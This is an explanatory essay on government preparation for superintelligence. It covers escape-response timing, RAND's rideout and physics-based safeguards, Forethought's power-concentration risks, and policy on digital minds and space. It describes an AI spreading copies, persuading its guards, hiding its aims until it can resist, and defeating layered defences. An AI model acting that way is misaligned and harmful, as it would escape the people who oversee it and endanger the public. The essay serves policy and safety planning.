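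One of Clarke's examples is the plan for a large oil spill in Alaska's Prince William Sound. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, the barge meant to carry the clean-up equipment was out of service and arrived hours later than planned. Planners had also assumed they could recover far more oil from the sea than anyone had managed in a large spill. Clarke found that planners often make an unfamiliar disaster look manageable by comparing it with a familiar one. An AI plan that borrows its recovery times from ordinary computer viruses would have this fault, because a virus doesn't study the response and change its methods, as a superintelligence might.

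A reviewer can start by telephoning everyone named in the plan at three in the morning, because people leave and companies reorganise. According to CTech, OpenAI reorganised its Preparedness team, whose job was to anticipate and contain extreme risks, days after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The company continued the work, but a government plan that listed the old team as its contact could have been out of date within the week.

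The reviewer should then add up the times. Suppose a plan allows 12 hours to detect an escape, 24 to attribute it, six for legal advice, 12 to obtain an order and six to carry it out, for a total of 60 hours. If the system doubles its number of copies every six hours, there will be 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 copies by the time the order takes effect, so the plan may fail even if it describes every step correctly. If the duty officer can disconnect the system as soon as someone detects the escape, the response takes 12 hours plus the time needed to disconnect it, and there may be only about four copies to find.

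Officials need to carry out the hardest steps for real, because they won't find a broken switch just by discussing the plan. They could disconnect part of a working data centre without warning its staff, or make an incident team work for a day without the internet or mobile phones. If a step is too dangerous to try even on a small scale, they should state in the plan that nobody knows whether it works.

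The plan should also state the point at which it would fail. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His admission is more useful to a government than a confident document would be, because ministers who know the response can't stop a superintelligence have a reason to act before one exists. A company that claims it could regain control of a system that had spread worldwide should have to demonstrate its method on a weaker system, in a closed network, against a team trying to make the method fail.

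## Preparing institutions and infrastructure for the arrival

Even a fast emergency response would leave hospitals, banks and power companies without some of their computers for hours or days, and they could cope only if they had prepared well in advance. Governments also have to prepare for a superintelligence that obeys its owners. A shutdown procedure is little help in that case, because the people who control it may be the ones using the system to take power.

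### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about an all-out race between countries that each expect the first AGI to bring an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and keep developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, not that it try to win the race or slow it. These measures would make an attack less effective and give American leaders more options however the technology develops.

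The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War, such as missile submarines. Because the submarines could survive a surprise attack, neither superpower had to launch its missiles at the first warning, which might have been false. Similarly, a government that expects its power grid and armed forces to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres in a panic.

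Rideout fits badly with deterrence by threatened sabotage, because a data centre that can survive an attack is also harder to sabotage. That may be a small loss, since according to the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A bigger weakness is that nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, whereas submarine designers had a rough idea of what a nuclear weapon could do. Rideout is therefore most convincing for the years before superintelligence, when rivals have powerful but recognisable weapons.

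Resilience would also help if AI caused many moderate accidents but no catastrophe. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another, however good the safety devices are. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects "normal AI accidents" for the same reason, as companies add unpredictable agents to already fragile systems. He cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

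Jackson argues that a country should judge its AI strategy by the benefits left after accidents. Suppose AI could earn two countries $100 billion a year each. One starts two years earlier but loses 40% of the gains to accidents, while the other loses only 20%. Eight years after the first country starts, both have accumulated $480 billion, and the more careful country then pulls ahead. The argument fails if the early starter can turn its lead into permanent dominance within those eight years.

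### Protecting critical systems from a superintelligence

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that some systems could be secured against a superintelligence, although most people who fear one assume it could break into anything. They suggest building defences on the limits of computation, information theory and physics, which would apply even to a superintelligence. Protecting a particular system this way is a narrower task than removing an AI that has spread worldwide, which Vermeer doubted existing tools could do.

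In their example, Alice and Bob exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. As AIvan becomes more capable, they move their encryption keys offline, shield their equipment so that it doesn't leak radio signals, and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a list of truly random numbers as long as the message, which they destroy after one use.

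The one-time pad shows why greater intelligence doesn't always help. Alice shifts each letter of her message by the next number on a secret random list she shares with Bob, who reverses the shifts. An eavesdropper who intercepts five scrambled letters can find one set of numbers that turns them into START and another, equally likely, that turns them into CLOSE. The scrambled text doesn't show which is right, so even unlimited computing power can't recover the message. But the pad doesn't stop an attacker from altering a message, so a command to a power station would also need proof of who sent it.

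AIvan could still steal the pad or persuade Bob to hand it over. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and each attempt risks exposure. They suggest requiring several people to approve important actions. If the AI has a 10% chance of persuading each of five people, and their decisions are independent, its chance of persuading all five is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or one in 100,000. That chance rises to 59% if the AI has a 90% chance with each person.

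### Whether any defence would hold

Critics of this approach can point out that humans have already beaten many of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges on a network with no internet connection. In informal experiments, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations and persuaded some of the people playing his guards to release him. A superintelligence could also discover a kind of attack that nobody has planned for, just as no medieval garrison planned for aircraft.

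Having many targets to protect makes the defenders' position worse. If a country has 10,000 important sites and each has a 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack, about ten would fall, and the chance that all 10,000 hold is about one in 22,000. An attacker can also buy the same equipment as the defenders and practise in private until it finds a method that works.

These objections are strong enough that no government should count on keeping a superintelligence out of everything. They are weaker against defences meant to limit how far a failure spreads. If each of the ten breached sites serves one town and can't send commands to the others, the country faces ten local emergencies rather than a national one. For the few systems where one breach would be a catastrophe, such as nuclear weapons controls, the safest choice is to keep AI agents out entirely and accept slower work.

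Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim only that layers of defence would slow the attacker and increase the chance of detection. If an attacker must pass four layers and has a 30% chance of exposing itself at each, the defenders have a 76% chance of noticing. If practice cuts the chance of exposure at each layer to 5%, the defenders' chance falls to 19%. The value of the delay also depends on whether anyone can use it to isolate the system, and an attacker that keeps improving may gain more from it than the defenders do.

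### Measures that are useful in any case

Some defences are worth having even if superintelligence never arrives. The planning rule *p* × *B* > *C* leaves out what a measure saves in ordinary emergencies. If that saving is *O* a year, and *p* and *C* are now the yearly probability of an attack and the yearly cost, the measure is worthwhile when

*O* + *p* × *B* > *C*.

If a preparation's annual savings in ordinary emergencies (*O*) exceed its annual cost (*C*), it is worth paying for whatever the annual probability of an attack by a superintelligence (*p*). Suppose a hospital group spends $3 million a year on offline records and drills without computers. Criminals shut down its network once every ten years on average, and the preparations save $35 million each time, or $3.5 million a year. The group should pay for them even if *p* is zero. A shielded control room that costs the same, saves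 only $500,000 a year in ordinary emergencies, and would avert $100 million in losses during an attack by a superintelligence is worth paying for only if *p* exceeds 2.5% a year.

| Measure | Value in ordinary emergencies | Value against a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Installing software patches quickly | High, because many criminals use known faults | Low against faults that only the attacker knows |
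| Manual controls and paper procedures | High in cyberattacks, storms and software failures | Good for as long as staff and supplies last |
| Offline copies of software and records | High after a ransomware attack | Good if the copies are older than the intrusion |
| Cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and disease monitoring | High in epidemics | Possibly good, even against an unfamiliar germ |
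| One-time pads and shielded rooms at ordinary utilities | Low | Useful for a few vital messages |
| Remote shelters with years of food | Very low | Useful only if the system doesn't search for survivors |

Fast patching becomes more valuable as AI gets better at hacking. If an AI system can turn a published software flaw into a working attack in a day, a water company that takes 30 days to install the patch is exposed for 29 days. Installing it in three days would cut the exposure to two days.

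In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews restored it within a few hours in most places because they could drive to the substations and switch the power back on by hand. A company that has since replaced its manual switches to save money, or retired the only people who knew how to use them, would take much longer to restore power.

The biological measures guard against diseases designed with the help of AI. Forethought recommends stockpiles of advanced protective equipment, systems that identify and track new pathogens, and far-UVC lamps, which kill germs in indoor air with a type of ultraviolet light. A good mask blocks particles whatever they contain, whereas a vaccine has to match a particular germ. The mask therefore has some of the one-time pad's advantage, because a more cleverly designed germ won't necessarily get past it.

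Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises also wanted stronger infrastructure before a crisis. A government should fund the first four measures in the table now. It could install the expensive shielding at a few vital sites and wait to shield the others until its estimate of *p* rises.

### How an obedient superintelligence could concentrate power

Strong infrastructure would not protect people from a government or company that controlled the superintelligence. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people will benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their own affairs and rival powers remain stable enough to let them build the institutions this requires.

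Today even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to collect taxes, and will fall if too many of them desert. Forethought warns that AI could remove this check by running the army, police and civil service with complete loyalty to one person. A million robot soldiers running the same model may in effect make a single decision about whether to fire on a crowd, where human soldiers would each decide for themselves.

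A president or prime minister could use such forces to stay in office illegally. An engineer at the company that supplied them, or a foreign hacker, could plant secret instructions in the software. Forethought thinks a leading AI company might even build its own robot army from nothing during a period of very rapid industrial growth.

Power could also become concentrated without anyone breaking the law. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) point out in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that wages have always been more evenly distributed than income from property. If machines replace most workers, more of the national income will go to whoever owns the machines. The early leaders in AI could then buy scarce minerals and sites for power stations, file patents on a huge scale, and lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

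Forethought expects the risk of a human takeover to come before the risk of an AI takeover, because an AI system could more easily help people who already have money and authority take over than do so alone. On that view, a government that waits for superintelligence to arrive before limiting the power of its owners will probably act too late.

### Proposed safeguards against a takeover

To keep any one group from controlling the technology, Forethought wants data centres and the main parts of the chip industry spread across several democracies, with many companies and countries able to use the leading models. Wider access would give more people a chance to misuse AI, so Forethought would withhold especially dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons, even from people who can use the models. Spreading out the data centres would also create more sites to inspect and defend.

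Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, but it is difficult to decide when they should refuse. Forethought gives the example of an AI told both to respect the American constitution and to obey the president, who then gives it a possibly unconstitutional order. An AI that refuses whenever it sees a 5% chance of illegality could paralyse the government, while one that refuses only when it is 99% certain would assist almost any coup that had a plausible legal excuse. A legislature should set this standard in public, and outside inspectors should check that the army's version of the AI follows the same rules as the public version.

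The institutions meant to restrain a government also need good AI. Forethought noted in 2025 that American and British officials who do sensitive work could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. A court or parliamentary committee with old tools may be unable to understand, or even read, what a ministry produces with a superintelligence. Secure access and training take time to arrange, so these bodies should start early.

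AI researchers have bargaining power while companies still need them, but they would lose most of it once AI could do their jobs. Forethought suggests that they organise and jointly refuse to work for any company or government that crosses certain lines.

### Criteria that opposing sides could accept

Bostrom and colleagues ask how superintelligence should change a person's existing views, rather than describing an ideal society, because people disagree about how much equality or government they want. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives each political position a direction to move in. For example, supporters of high and low taxes might both move towards more sharing but still disagree about the amount.

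| Heading | What a good policy should achieve |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Safe and reasonably quick progress, order during rapid change, and the ability to take drastic action if countries would otherwise fail to prevent a catastrophe |
| Allocation | Some benefit for everyone, and no needlessly large or sudden shifts in wealth and power |
| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds, and sensible limits on how many people create |
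| Process | Wise and technically competent decision-makers who can act fast and adapt the rules |

Bostrom and colleagues argue that because everyone shares the risk from superintelligence, fairness entitles everyone to part of the gains. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI, for example, could die in a catastrophe it caused. They also calculate that paying everyone in the world $40,000 a year would take only 5% of world output if output were 50 to 75 times its 2017 level. Output would have to double about six times, which would take roughly 140 years at 3% annual growth but about eight years at the 70% growth in the *AI 2040* scenario. In a world that rich, Bostrom and colleagues care more about ensuring that the powerful give something than about making them very generous.

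The criteria can conflict. The drastic action under "efficiency" might mean worldwide surveillance or a single world authority, which would be the most extreme concentration of power possible. Another proposal is to let governments change constitutions quickly, which an aspiring dictator would also want. A reasonable compromise is to make technical rules easy to change while keeping slow procedures for changing the rules on elections, term limits and control of the armed forces.

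### Forethought's list of challenges

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that controlling AI is only one of many problems superintelligence would bring. They estimated in 2025 that the research capacity of AI systems was growing at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human researchers. They calculate that a 600-fold increase in total research effort over ten years, nearly doubling each year, could produce a century of technological progress in a decade.

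People and institutions would not speed up to match the pace of events. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the participants had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose preparing now for a challenge if it will arrive before superintelligence can help with it, or if an opportunity to deal with it will close before then. Some people think only alignment needs attention now, because the other problems won't matter if alignment fails, and an aligned superintelligence can solve them if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For instance, searching by hand for new drugs has limited value if AI will soon do it far better.

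Opportunities can close because early decisions set precedents, because treaties and elections take years, or because people learn who is going to win. Early work can also be worthwhile if it makes superintelligent advice available sooner, to more people, or in a more honest form. The table applies the test to most of their list.

| Challenge | Example | Why it can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI | A system hides its aims until it can resist | Arrives early |
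| Destructive technology | Engineered germs or swarms of tiny drones | Arrives early |
| Concentration of power | One leader controls an automated army | Arrives early, and the chance to agree limits closes |
| Damage to public reasoning | AI makes false claims extremely persuasive | Arrives early |
| Competitive pressure | Countries cut safety to keep up | The chance to agree limits closes |
| Permanent values | A regime uses AI to preserve its ideology forever | The chance to prevent it closes |
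| Digital minds | Companies create AI that might suffer | Early laws and habits set precedents |
| Resources in space | One country claims the best asteroids | Early treaties set precedents |

They are willing to leave nanotechnology and methods of reshaping people's preferences mostly until later, though they would still like a few experts to study them. They also expect problems nobody has imagined yet, which only better general decision-making can prepare us for.

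The test covers only whether a superintelligence will be able to help, but a system can be aligned with its owner and still be useless to everyone else. A planner should therefore also ask who will control the system. If the answer is unknown, any task that involves limiting the owner's power has to be done before the system arrives.

### Applying the test to income, digital minds and space

Sharing the income from AI passes the test for early action, though most of the details can wait. Countries and companies have a reason to agree to share while they don't know who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of ending up with everything and otherwise gets nothing, and it values resources by their square root, so that each extra unit is worth less than the last. A guaranteed fifth of the total is then worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45 to it, more than twice its expected value of 0.20 without a deal. Once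 it has won, giving up a fifth would reduce the value of what it holds from 1 to √0.8 ≈ 0.89, so it would have no selfish reason to sign.

A winner might break the agreement anyway, so moving shares in AI companies into a public fund beforehand is safer than relying on a promise to pay later. A winner who controlled the army could still take the shares back. A legislature could also pass a law now that automatically starts payments to citizens if wages' share of national income falls by ten percentage points. It can set the size of the payments later, once it knows how much money is available.

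The rights of digital beings are harder to divide this way, because nobody knows which AI systems, if any, can suffer. A future superintelligence might help answer that question, but companies could create billions of such beings before then and build their businesses around owning them. Companies also have reasons to make some AI systems seem human and to train others to deny having any interests, so an AI system's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it can suffer.

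Forethought considers research the most urgent task and suggests a few minimum standards. Sentient systems should be able to state their interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and signal that they want to leave their situation. A ban on simulating living people without their consent would not require a theory of consciousness. Granting AIs rights to own property or make contracts early is riskier, because these rights might make a takeover easier, though they might also give an AI a peaceful way to pursue its aims.

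Legislators should avoid promising one vote to each digital person until they have a way to stop copying from multiplying votes. If a country gave the vote to one million digital citizens whose number doubled every month, they would outnumber 200 million human voters within eight months. Bostrom and colleagues mention a possible solution in which a copy shares its original's vote, so copying adds no voting power. Legislators need not adopt it now.

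Claims in space may need to be settled before other matters, even though they look the easiest to postpone. In 2025, Forethought expected governments to make major new agreements on space by about 2027. The last significant agreement has remained effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that used a temporary lead in robotics to claim most of the rest could dominate other countries without attacking anyone.

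A treaty could restrict large claims in space without deciding who should eventually own what. Forethought suggests rules that take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins or when the space economy reaches 1% the size of Earth's. It also suggests requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System. The consent rule deliberately postpones the ownership question until superintelligence can help, and it would hold back little activity today because nobody is ready to settle another star.

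### Whether early rules would entrench mistakes

All three examples involve making rules for a world that nobody understands yet. A government in 1925 could not have written sensible laws for the internet, and trying to might have held the internet back. Lobbyists for today's companies would influence the drafting. Mistakes could also last for decades, as the existing space treaty has, and Forethought warns that AI could enforce some agreements indefinitely, even after every party regrets them.

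These are good reasons to avoid detailed codes, but without new rules, an AI belongs to whoever built it, and the first company to reach an asteroid will probably keep what it finds. Those who benefit will then defend the arrangement with far more money and power than they have now.

Waiting to legislate doesn't guarantee better drafting either. Bostrom and colleagues worry about bad regulation passed in haste during the transition. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the blog Noahpinion, similarly argues for preparing now, because a backlash against disruption could lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. A modest law that a legislature debated for two years is likely to be better than one it wrote in the week after a disaster.

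The usual remedy is to make early rules temporary or conditional, which works well for rules on digital minds and space. If a rule on digital welfare expires after five years, legislators have to look at new evidence before renewing it. But expiry dates are dangerous for limits on power. If a ban on private robot armies were due to expire in 2032, the company or leader best placed to build one would only have to block the renewal. Such limits should stay in force until a legislature votes to replace them, and nobody should be able to program AI systems to keep enforcing them after that vote.
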